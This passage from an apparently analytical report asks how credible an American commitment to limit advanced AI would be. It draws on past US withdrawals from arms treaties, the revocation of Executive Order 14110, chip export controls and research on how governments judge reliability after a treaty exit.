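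The administration had spent most of 2001 trying to persuade Russia to join it in leaving the treaty, but President Putin refused. He said that Russia had been ready to modify the treaty, but that the Americans would discuss only a joint exit. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld largely confirmed this, saying the two sides had spent "the better part of the year" looking for a way to withdraw together. It is hard to know how much change Putin would have accepted, because in 2000 Russia had rejected the Clinton administration's proposal for a narrower change to allow a missile defense site in Alaska.

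*The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (Acton, 2021) bases its case against leaving partly on the number of interceptors. The treaty allowed 100 in North Dakota, and the United States has since deployed only 44, in Alaska and California. These had hit their targets in 11 of 19 tests, none of which involved more than one incoming long-range missile. Acton concludes that the United States could have built a roughly equivalent defence against North Korea without leaving. This is persuasive about the number of interceptors but less so about the law, because the administration wanted to defend the whole country and test interceptors at sea, and the treaty forbade both.

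The US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took effect on 13 June 2002, and two days later work began on interceptor silos in Alaska. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, wrote that leaving would not cause an arms race with Russia. On 14 June, Russia responded to the withdrawal by declaring itself no longer bound by START II, the second Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. The Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002) reprints Wolfowitz's article and Russia's response.

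START II would have limited the United States and Russia to 3,500 deployed long-range warheads each and banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Their presidents signed it in 1993, but it never took effect. Russia ratified it in 2000 on the condition that it would enter into force only if the United States approved a 1997 package clarifying the ABM Treaty, and Clinton never sent that package to the Senate. *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II* (Boese, 2002) therefore describes Russia's announcement that it was no longer bound by the treaty as mostly symbolic. In May 2002 Bush and Putin had also signed a new treaty with a lower limit of 2,200 warheads, but it left out the ban on land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Russia had disliked that ban because its forces relied on such missiles more heavily than American forces did.

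Putin's first reaction to the American withdrawal was mild. On the day Bush announced it, Putin called it a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security because Russia already had the means to penetrate missile defences (Atomic Archive, *Russian President Vladimir Putin’s response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, 2001).

### Whether the exit led to Russia's new weapons

On 1 March 2018, however, Putin presented a set of new nuclear-capable weapons to the Russian parliament and described them as the answer to the American exit from the ABM treaty, according to TASS's *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons*. If he was right, the exit had worse consequences for the United States than it had expected.

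| Weapon | What it is | Link to the ABM exit |
|---|---|---|
| Avangard | A glider that a missile launches and that manoeuvres in the upper atmosphere | Strong: Russia revived a Soviet project after the exit |
| Burevestnik | A nuclear-powered cruise missile | Plausible: its range would let it fly around defences |
| Poseidon | A nuclear-powered underwater drone | Plausible: missile defences cannot stop it |
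| Sarmat | A heavy long-range missile | Weak: it replaces an ageing Soviet missile |
| Kinzhal | A shorter-range missile that an aircraft launches | Weak: it adapts an existing missile for regional targets |

Avangard is the best evidence for Putin's claim. Chatham House, a British research institute, traces it to a Soviet project named Albatross, which Russia revived after the United States left the treaty. Acton dates the first test to about 2004, two years after the withdrawal. A glider also makes sense as a response to missile defence, because an interceptor built to hit a warhead on a predictable arc will struggle against one that changes course. According to Starchak (2026), in *Russia’s Latest Weapons Have Left Strategic Stability on the Brink of Collapse*, Putin warned in 2001 that Russia would develop nuclear weapons that did not follow ballistic paths. Sergei Ivanov, the defence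 minister from 2001 to 2007, later suggested that work on the new weapons took about a fifth of the military research budget in those years.

But Soviet designers had worked on Albatross in the 1980s, while the ABM Treaty was in force. It was part of a package of programmes meant to counter President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for defences that would include weapons in space. Most of these programmes predated Reagan's plan, and the defence industry had used the American threat to win support for work it already wanted to do. It may have done the same after 2002. Starchak identifies a second motive, fear that accurate American conventional missiles might destroy Russian nuclear forces in a first strike. The ABM Treaty did not limit those missiles.

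Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, argue more broadly against blaming arms races on American decisions. They quote Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, who said of the Soviets, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Much of their evidence concerns the Cold War or comes from interviews with former American officials, including Robert Joseph, who had worked on the ABM withdrawal in the Bush White House. They also cite a 1995 Pentagon study which found that the needs of Soviet industry drove the size of the build-up, but that the Soviets also responded to advances in American technology. Missile defence is such an advance, so the study fits Putin's claim about Avangard fairly well.

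The exit probably sped up Avangard and may have helped the two nuclear-powered weapons get funding. Russia would almost certainly have built something like Sarmat anyway. American defences remain too small to stop a Russian attack, so Russia was responding less to the interceptors in Alaska than to what the United States might build without a treaty limiting it. That fear has since become more realistic. In September 2025 Putin warned that Russia would respond to Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence, because it includes interceptors in space, according to CSIS's *Russia’s Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile*. The ABM Treaty had banned such interceptors.

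China was never a party to the treaty, but Acton argues that it has also responded to American missile defences. It has put multiple warheads on some of its long-range missiles, and in 2021 it twice tested a weapon that enters orbit before releasing a glider.

### The INF Treaty, 1987 to 2019

President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It banned all nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but allowed missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

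The INF Treaty allowed far more intrusive verification than the ABM Treaty. Inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed, visited bases at short notice and kept a permanent post outside a missile factory in each country. The treaty had no end date, but the right to inspect expired after 13 years, in May 2001, and each side again had to rely on its own satellites and other intelligence.

The dispute that ended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces treaty concerned a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The Obama administration publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained how American officials believed Russia had done it. The treaty let a country test a missile at long range from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for a ship or aircraft. Coats said Russia had tested the 9M729 this way to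 well over 500 kilometres, and had then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each test could look legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile that could fly a banned distance.

Russia denied this and said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed foreign military officials the launcher and the missile's container, but nobody could tell the range from the display. The American finding gained support in October 2025, when Ukrainian officials said Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

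Russia also accused the United States of violations, citing its armed drones and the target missiles used in missile-defence tests. Its most serious charge concerned a missile-defence base in Romania, whose launchers were similar to those that fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from American ships. Washington replied that the Romanian launchers lacked the equipment to fire Tomahawks. On 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched Tomahawk from a launcher of the same family. The test made Russia's concern look more reasonable, though it did not prove that the base in Romania had broken the treaty.

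China was the other reason for leaving. According to the Baker Institute, a research centre at Rice University, China had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of ground-based missiles that could hit American ships and bases in East Asia. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's missiles would violate the treaty if China were a party. Russia had similar worries about its neighbours. In 2007 Russia and the United States jointly invited other countries to adopt the same ban, but no country with a large missile force did.

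Trump said in October 2018 that he would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces treaty, and NATO's foreign ministers agreed in December that Russia had violated it. The United States gave six months' notice in February 2019 and said it would stay if Russia destroyed the missiles that violated the treaty. Russia suspended its participation within a day. The treaty ended on 2 August. China rejected Trump's proposal for a wider agreement that would include its missiles.

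New deployments came slowly. For several years Russia said it would not deploy such missiles unless the United States did. In April 2024 the US Army sent a launcher that can fire Tomahawks to the Philippines for an exercise and left it there. That November Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Russia formally abandoned that pledge in August 2025.

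### New START expires without a replacement

New START was the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces. Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed it in 2010, and it limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It had a ten-year term that the parties could extend once, by up to five years. Trump and Putin had not agreed on an extension when Trump left office in January 2021. The change of president kept the limit in force, because Biden and Putin completed an extension on 3 February, two days before the treaty would have expired.

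Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, after the United States backed Ukraine in the war, but said it would stay within the treaty's limits. Mallory Stewart, the State Department official responsible for arms control, told Kimball and Giacomo (2024), in *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, that American intelligence agencies believed Russia had not exceeded the limits by the end of 2023. She added that officials could be less confident of this without the treaty's verification procedures.

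In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's numerical limits for another year. Starchak doubts that the offer meant much, because a year was too short to negotiate a new treaty and the extension would have held back an American build-up while Russia kept new weapons that the old limits did not cover. The United States said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). New START expired on 5 February 2026.

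Nothing has replaced New START. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a new deal. When the six months ended in August, a source told Kommersant there was no dialogue. In September a Kremlin spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

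On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026), but set no limits or timetable. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the ground that its arsenal is much smaller (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

New START had an end date, so no president had to withdraw from it. This makes it harder to say who was responsible for its end. Russia had stopped the inspections, and the United States did not accept Russia's offer to keep the limits. If a pause on AI lapsed in the same way, each government could blame the other.

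### Unreliability or enforcement

The argument that American promises are unreliable starts with the ABM and INF treaties. Their terms gave both unlimited duration, but in each case a president withdrew on his own authority. Russia could not have preserved the ABM Treaty by complying with it, because the American complaint was about other countries. The Clinton administration had called the treaty a cornerstone of strategic stability, but George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal within a year of succeeding Clinton.

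Politics also mattered to the INF exit. Obama had accused Russia of the same violation but stayed in the treaty to press Russia to comply. In 2011, three years before the United States accused Russia of cheating, John Bolton publicly argued that the treaty should either include China and others or end. He was Trump's national security adviser when the United States left. Some officials would therefore have wanted to leave even if Russia had complied. TIME's *The end of a US-Russia arms treaty spells long-term trouble* (2019) accepts that Russia broke the treaty, but says European leaders saw the exit as another sign that they could not depend on the United States.

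On the other hand, a treaty that one party is breaking restrains only the other party. After publicly accusing Russia of a violation, the United States waited more than four years, won its allies' agreement that Russia was at fault, and gave Russia six months to destroy the missiles. If the United States had stayed in the treaty, Russia would have learned that it could cheat without being punished. As the repeated game suggests, leaving a treaty to punish a violation can make later promises more credible.

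| | ABM Treaty | INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Years in force | Almost 30 | 31 |
| Presidents in office during that time | Seven | Six |
| Did the American notice rest on a Russian violation? | No | Yes |
| Third countries that influenced the exit | North Korea, Iran and others | China |
| What Russia could have done to keep the treaty | Agree to much wider defences, perhaps | Destroy the 9M729, according to Washington |

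Both treaties also lasted a long time. A speaker in the Heritage Foundation's *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal* concluded that it is "extremely difficult" to leave a ratified treaty, even one with an exit clause. The speaker was arguing against the test-ban treaty, whose supporters said that the United States could always leave if it needed to test. Someone who favours leaving treaties has a motive to stress the difficulty, but the treaties' dates support the point.

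The two withdrawals can also be used to estimate the reversal risk, q, roughly. Each treaty outlasted seven presidential elections and ended under the winner of the eighth, so there were two exits in 16 terms, or 12.5 per cent per term. In the earlier model, China would accept this risk in all three cases where the temptation payoff T was 5, but in none where it was 9. If China expected to comply and so counted only the ABM exit, the risk would be one in 16, or 6.25 per cent. China would then also accept the deal, but only barely, in the case where T was 9 and the United States left openly.

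These estimates come from two treaties chosen because they ended, so the estimates are probably too high for arms treaties in general. The United States remains in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which also have no end date. But the estimates may be too low for an AI treaty, because the temptation to leave would be greater.

The 2019 withdrawal from the INF Treaty is better described as enforcement than as bad faith, although the wish to match China's missiles made the decision easier. The 2001 withdrawal from the ABM Treaty was lawful, but it is the more worrying precedent for a rival that intends to comply. China could reduce the risk of a withdrawal like the INF one by complying and letting inspectors confirm it, but it could do little to prevent one like the ABM withdrawal, which began with changes outside the treaty.

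### When the bargain changes

Both treaties set permanent limits, but the conditions that had made those limits attractive changed. The ABM Treaty suited the United States and the Soviet Union in 1972, when each mainly feared the other. By 2001 American leaders were worried about North Korea, and technology had made a limited defence seem feasible. The INF Treaty likewise suited two rivals facing each other in Europe, until China's missiles made it a disadvantage for the United States in Asia.

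In one case of the earlier model, China would tolerate a reversal risk of up to 37.5 per cent. Suppose a third country then starts developing advanced AI, so that mutual restraint gives the two parties less safety than before and R falls from 3 to 2. The highest risk China would tolerate drops to 6.25 per cent, just as it did when T rose from 5 to 9. A deal can therefore become fragile even if neither party has more to gain from cheating.

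Third countries could undermine an AI limit sooner than they undermined the missile treaties. China needed decades to build its missile force, but better training methods and cheaper chips could let more countries build advanced models in a few years. The same progress would weaken a fixed cap on computing power, since developers could produce more capable models without exceeding it. One government might then want a stricter cap while the other preferred to keep the old one.

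The missile treaties also show that a procedure for making changes may not be enough. The ABM Treaty had regular reviews and a standing commission, and its parties amended it in 1974. But the 1997 package, which both governments had signed, failed because it never reached the Senate. An AI treaty would face the same obstacle if every important update needed another two-thirds vote. The INF Treaty had a different weakness. Its ban continued after its inspections ended, and Russia developed the 9M729 after the inspectors had left.

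An AI limit might give rivals less warning of an American buildup than the missile treaties did. The United States had destroyed the missiles banned by the INF Treaty, and almost five years passed between its exit and the arrival of the launcher in the Philippines. That gave Russia time to anticipate the deployment. If American AI companies had kept their chips and staff under an AI limit, China might have only days.

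## AI rules and pledges made by presidents alone

President Biden issued the first broad American rules on advanced AI by executive order on 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked them 448 days later, on 20 January 2025, after a single presidential election, whereas the two missile treaties each lasted through seven. No American commitment to limit AI has gone through the Senate or Congress, so the most direct evidence of what happens to such commitments when the government changes comes from this order and from the pledges that presidents made to other countries at about the same time.

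### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Most of Biden's order directed federal agencies to write guidance, hire specialists or study risks, but one part imposed duties on private companies. A president needs existing legal power to do this, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act. Congress passed this law in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the government direct industry and collect information from it for national defence.

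Companies developing the most powerful models had to tell the government about planned and ongoing training runs, how they protected the models from theft, and how the models performed in safety tests. The order set the threshold at 10²⁶ total calculations in a training run, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ calculations per second.

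The thresholds for models and clusters fit together. At full speed, the smallest reportable cluster would reach the main model threshold in:

10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days

At 40 per cent of the cluster's theoretical speed, a training run would take about a month. The government could therefore expect to know about a facility before a company used it to train a reportable model. The model threshold was high for its time. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023.

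The order did not limit training. A company whose model did badly in a safety test had to report the result but could still release the model. The order was closer to the monitoring that an AI limit would need than to a limit itself.

The government carried out much of the order. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun using the Defense Production Act to collect the reports. The department also set up an AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their new models before and after release. By the order's first anniversary, the White House counted more than 100 completed actions.

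However, the reporting duty never had a firm legal basis. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports, but Biden left office before the department finished it. The same happened to a rule that would have made American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. Critics also argued that Congress had not meant a law about wartime production to be used to supervise commercial software. No court ruled on that objection before Trump revoked the order.

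### What survived the revocation

The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal the order, which it described as dangerous and a hindrance to innovation. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked it along with 77 other orders and memoranda. He did not need a vote or a notice period, or have to show that the order had failed.

If the Commerce Department had finished its regulation, repealing it would have taken the new administration more work, because agencies usually have to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons before they repeal a regulation. That might have delayed the end of the reporting duty by some months, though officials could have stopped enforcing it in the meantime.

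Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, and write an action plan within 180 days. It did not replace the reporting duty. The action plan, published in July 2025, concentrated on building data centres, exporting American technology and removing regulation.

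Some of the earlier work continued under other names. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said that regulators had used national security as a pretext for restricting innovators. But the centre was still to make voluntary testing agreements with companies and evaluate models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign rules that burdened American companies. The White House budget office replaced Biden's rules on the government's use of AI but kept the requirement that agencies test systems before using them for high-impact decisions.

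Even the 10²⁶ threshold survived, in a 2025 California statute that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

The parts that lasted within the federal government either asked companies for voluntary cooperation or governed federal agencies. The new administration dropped the reporting requirement, the only part that compelled private developers to act. This is a bad sign for an AI limit, which would have to compel developers to do much more than report.

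### Pledges to other governments

Biden's administration also made several promises abroad, none of which capped AI development. They show how a new president treats a predecessor's pledge, but not how one would treat a burdensome limit.

| Pledge | Legal form | Days until Trump took office | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | Political commitment | 446 | The United States refused to sign the statement from the 2025 summit in Paris |
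| Council of Europe convention, 5 September 2024 | Signed treaty, not ratified | 137 | No sign of progress towards ratification |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, 16 November 2024 | Political commitment | 65 | Neither side has publicly renounced it |

At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. They promised to work together to understand the risks, and further summits followed in Seoul and then Paris. The Paris summit took place in February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office. Vice President JD Vance said there that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration calling for AI to be inclusive,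 safe and sustainable, but the United States and Britain did not sign.

The United States broke no promise in Paris, because the Bletchley Declaration did not oblige anyone to sign later declarations. But China could point out that it stayed in a process that the United States helped start and stepped away from 15 months later.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention, the first binding international treaty devoted to AI, for signature in September 2024. It requires governments to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it lets each party decide how to apply those principles to private companies and exempts national security. The United States signed on the first day, along with Britain and the EU. Biden left office before the United States had ratified the convention, and the Trump administration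 has shown no interest in ratifying it.

The administration also does not appear to have formally renounced the US signature on the AI convention. Its January 2026 list of 66 international bodies to leave included the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, but not the convention. The United States may therefore still have a signatory's limited duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. That duty would mean little in practice, because the convention leaves governments so much discretion.

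The statement on nuclear weapons is the most relevant of these pledges because the other party was China. Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, after Trump had won the election. According to both governments' official accounts, the two leaders affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not sign a treaty or agree on any way to check compliance.

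This promise has probably lasted because keeping it requires little sacrifice. American military planners already intended to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, and a president has an obvious interest in not handing that decision to a machine. In December 2024 Congress also wrote into the annual defence law that AI should not weaken the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. In the earlier model, this means the temptation payoff T was close to the reward R, so even a rival who expected a high risk of reversal would have little reason to break the deal.

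### The understandings of 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but announced no second meeting before Biden left office. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Specialists consulted for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* saw promise, though uncertain, in the channels announced at the summit.

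The new talks began in September 2026. China's commerce ministry called them the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China's state broadcaster CCTV said the talks were led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also lead the trade negotiations. The first session came 28 months after the Geneva meeting. Neither government broke a promise in that time, but officials could have used it to agree on basic definitions. Because the talks are tied to trade, a dispute over tariffs could also interrupt them.

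A few days later Xi visited Washington, and both governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes the two official wordings, which differ slightly. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese text kept the term AI and said "in November". According to Berkowitz's report of the White House fact sheet, the two sides had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh and does not mention such an agreement. If the two governments give different accounts of what to call the technology, they will probably find it hard to agree on what counts as a forbidden training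 run.

Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover sharing testing methods and that the channel would carry direct alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

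Some Chinese commentators wanted more precise commitments. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue), Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, proposed that the two countries first define what counts as a major risk, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what would follow if one side failed to report. It argued that the channel for reporting incidents could not remain a verbal promise.

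The next exchange was still due on 17 November, and by early December neither government appeared to have announced that it had taken place. Officials may have met quietly around the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, but there is no public confirmation.

Xi and Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure that it always remains under human control. It does not mention an agreement on military decisions. The claim that there was one comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved. He first referred to "any military decisions" but then to "major military actions", which would leave smaller ones to machines.

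On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

| Step in 2026 | American account | Chinese account | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | Next exchange by November | Next exchange in November | Political commitment |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed | Political commitment |
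| Humans in military decisions (November) | Agreed, according to Bessent | Xi called for human control of AI, with no mention of an agreement | At most a political commitment, apparently unwritten |

The November 2026 understanding covers much more than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But the evidence for it is weaker, because the two governments did not record it in almost the same terms, as they did the 2024 statement. China or a later American president could deny that the 2026 understanding ever existed.

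On the day of the summit, Trump also told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted his warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control. Trump's position is consistent with what Bessent reported, because a government can agree that people should approve major military operations while rejecting any limit on how capable AI systems become. The administration has so far accepted only promises about how AI is used and how governments communicate about it.

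A fourth meeting between Trump and Xi in 2026 is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### A change of policy without an election

In the earlier model, the reversal risk q covers only promises ended by a new government. A president can also change course in the middle of a term, as Trump did on AI in June 2026.

The second Trump administration spent its first year removing rules for AI developers. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model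 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a Lawfare analysis, concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

Export controls can affect products sold in the United States because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export. A company that cannot separate its American users from its foreign ones may have to withdraw a model from everyone.

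The June episode is partly reassuring for a country considering an AI limit with the United States, because it showed that the American government can take a leading model off the market within days under existing law. An administration might be able to begin enforcing a limit without waiting for Congress, at least for models that companies offer to the public. It is less clear whether export controls could stop a company from training a model that only its American staff would use.

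The same episode also showed how much depends on one administration's current view, as the government lifted the restriction as quickly as it had imposed it. Foreign governments also have little information to help them predict the next decision. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), a report by The Information, said officials were still withholding details of the framework in early November.

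The model can include this second source of doubt. Let r be the chance per term that a president abandons a commitment without any change of government. If r is independent of q, the total chance that the deal ends in a term is:

1 − (1 − q)(1 − r)

With q at 25 per cent and r at 20 per cent, the total is 40 per cent, slightly more than the 37.5 per cent China would tolerate in even the most favourable of the six cases. If q stays at 25 per cent, r can be no higher than about 17 per cent, or one term in six. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that a deal could survive the risk of elections and still fail because the president who signed it might change their mind.

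### Why chip controls have lasted

Presidents of both parties have restricted China's access to advanced chips. In his first term, Trump cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made with American technology. In October 2022, Biden barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to all of China, and Trump has kept controls in place since returning to office.

The level of the controls has been much less stable than their existence:

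| Date | President | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden | Bars sales of the most advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | Biden | Extends the ban to chips that Nvidia, the leading maker, had redesigned to comply with it |
| January 2025 | Biden | Issues a rule limiting chip exports to most of the world |
| April 2025 | Trump | Requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China |
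| May 2025 | Trump | Drops Biden's worldwide rule before companies have to comply |
| July and August 2025 | Trump | Allows H20 sales again, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump | Announces that Nvidia may sell China the more powerful H200, in return for 25 per cent |
| November 2026 | Trump | Tightens access to chips, including those in data centres outside China |

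After the November changes, Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the summit.

Chip controls have outlasted Biden's AI order partly because they rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, whose main powers have no expiry date. Congress passed the act as part of a defence law that the Senate approved by 87 votes to 10. The Commerce Department already had officials, licensing procedures and penalties for enforcing export rules, but it had to build the reporting system for AI developers from scratch.

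But the law cannot be the whole explanation, because Biden's AI order also relied on an act of Congress. Politics probably matters more. Chip controls hold back a rival, which appeals to both parties, and a president who relaxes them risks looking weak on China. The reporting duty applied to American companies, and its opponents could present it as an obstacle in the race against China.

A mutual AI limit would have the same political disadvantages as the reporting duty, on a larger scale. It would restrict American companies directly, and opponents could say it did China a favour. Chip controls also require no trust, since the United States can impose them without China's cooperation. Their survival is therefore weak evidence about whether later presidents would keep a promise to restrain American developers.

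Commercial pressure has already weakened the controls. Nvidia argued that the restrictions cost it sales and helped its Chinese competitors, and the administration relaxed them twice in 2025. A limit on training would affect more companies, and they would share an interest in changing it.

The changes in the table also happened without Congress repealing anything. The 2018 act gives presidents broad power over exports but does not specify which chips China may buy. If an AI law likewise authorised a cap without setting its level, each president could raise the cap until it restricted no one.

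### What Congress has put into law

As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed any statute limiting the development of the most capable AI systems, and it has not written the reporting duty from Biden's order into law. Proposals by senators Sanders, Hawley and Blumenthal, and others are still only bills or calls for legislation.

Congress has regulated some uses of AI. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress has also used annual defence laws to direct how the Pentagon studies, buys and manages AI systems. None of these laws would prevent a company from training a more capable model.

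In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a large budget bill that the House had passed. California passed its AI safety law that September, and New York passed one in December. Also in December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so these laws are in one respect harder for a president to remove than Biden's federal rules were.

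Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested that federal cooperation might be slow but that California could go first, build trust and then extend the arrangement, Yuyuan Tantian reported. Several leading AI developers are based in California, so its rules could have a wide effect. But the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties and requires Congress to consent to their agreements with foreign powers. California could pass a law that matched one in China and exchange information informally with the Chinese government. It could not by itself give China a binding promise, and Congress could override the state's law with a federal one.

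## What studies find about trust after a withdrawal

The United States has left several treaties since 2001 and revoked its main AI order after one election. How much this record would count against a new American promise depends on how governments learn from one another's behaviour, and political scientists disagree about that.

### Competing explanations

Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* sets out the theory that withdrawing from a treaty gives a country a general reputation for unreliability. A government that leaves shows that ratification does not bind it, so other governments should trust its promises less. Withdrawals are public, so countries outside the treaty should lose trust too. Under this theory, China in the earlier model would raise its estimate of the reversal risk q after any American exit, even from a treaty China never joined.

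Other researchers think reputations are narrower. A country might have a bad name on climate and a good one on arms control. A reputation might also belong to a leader, in which case a new president would start afresh. After Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956, for example, American officials had to judge how much of Soviet behaviour had come from Stalin and how much from the party system that outlived him.

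A more sceptical theory is that withdrawal has no effect of its own. Governments cooperate while it suits them. When their interests or leaders change, they cooperate less, and leaving a treaty is one sign of that. On this view, China should pay attention to what the United States stands to gain from AI, and would learn little more from past American withdrawals.

Schmidt proposes that direct experience matters most, because the remaining members of an abandoned treaty have had a promise to them broken and suffer the consequences, while outsiders have only read about it. When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the remaining parties expressed disappointment and reaffirmed the deal. The prime minister of Australia, which was not a party, regretted the decision but noted that President Trump had long promised it.

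| Theory | Who cooperates less with the country that leaves? | When does cooperation fall? |
|---|---|---|
| General reputation | All countries | After the exit |
| Changed interests | Treaty members | Before the exit |
| Direct experience | Treaty members | After the exit |

### Schmidt's study of treaty exits

Schmidt tested these predictions with the United Nations' public register of treaties. Between 1945 and 2010, governments deposited 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties. They withdrew 1,430 times, but most of these exits were cooperative, such as the joint dissolution of the Warsaw Pact in 1991. In 572 cases, one country left while others remained bound. The main analysis covers the 222 exits that were the first from their treaty, because one departure often prompts others, which members may start to expect. All but two of the 222 complied with the timing rules in the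 treaty's withdrawal clause. One exception was China's exit from the International Rice Commission without the required six months' notice.

To measure cooperation, Schmidt counted how many of the departing country's existing treaties each country ratified per year. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties to which the United States already belonged, so its score towards the United States that year was four.

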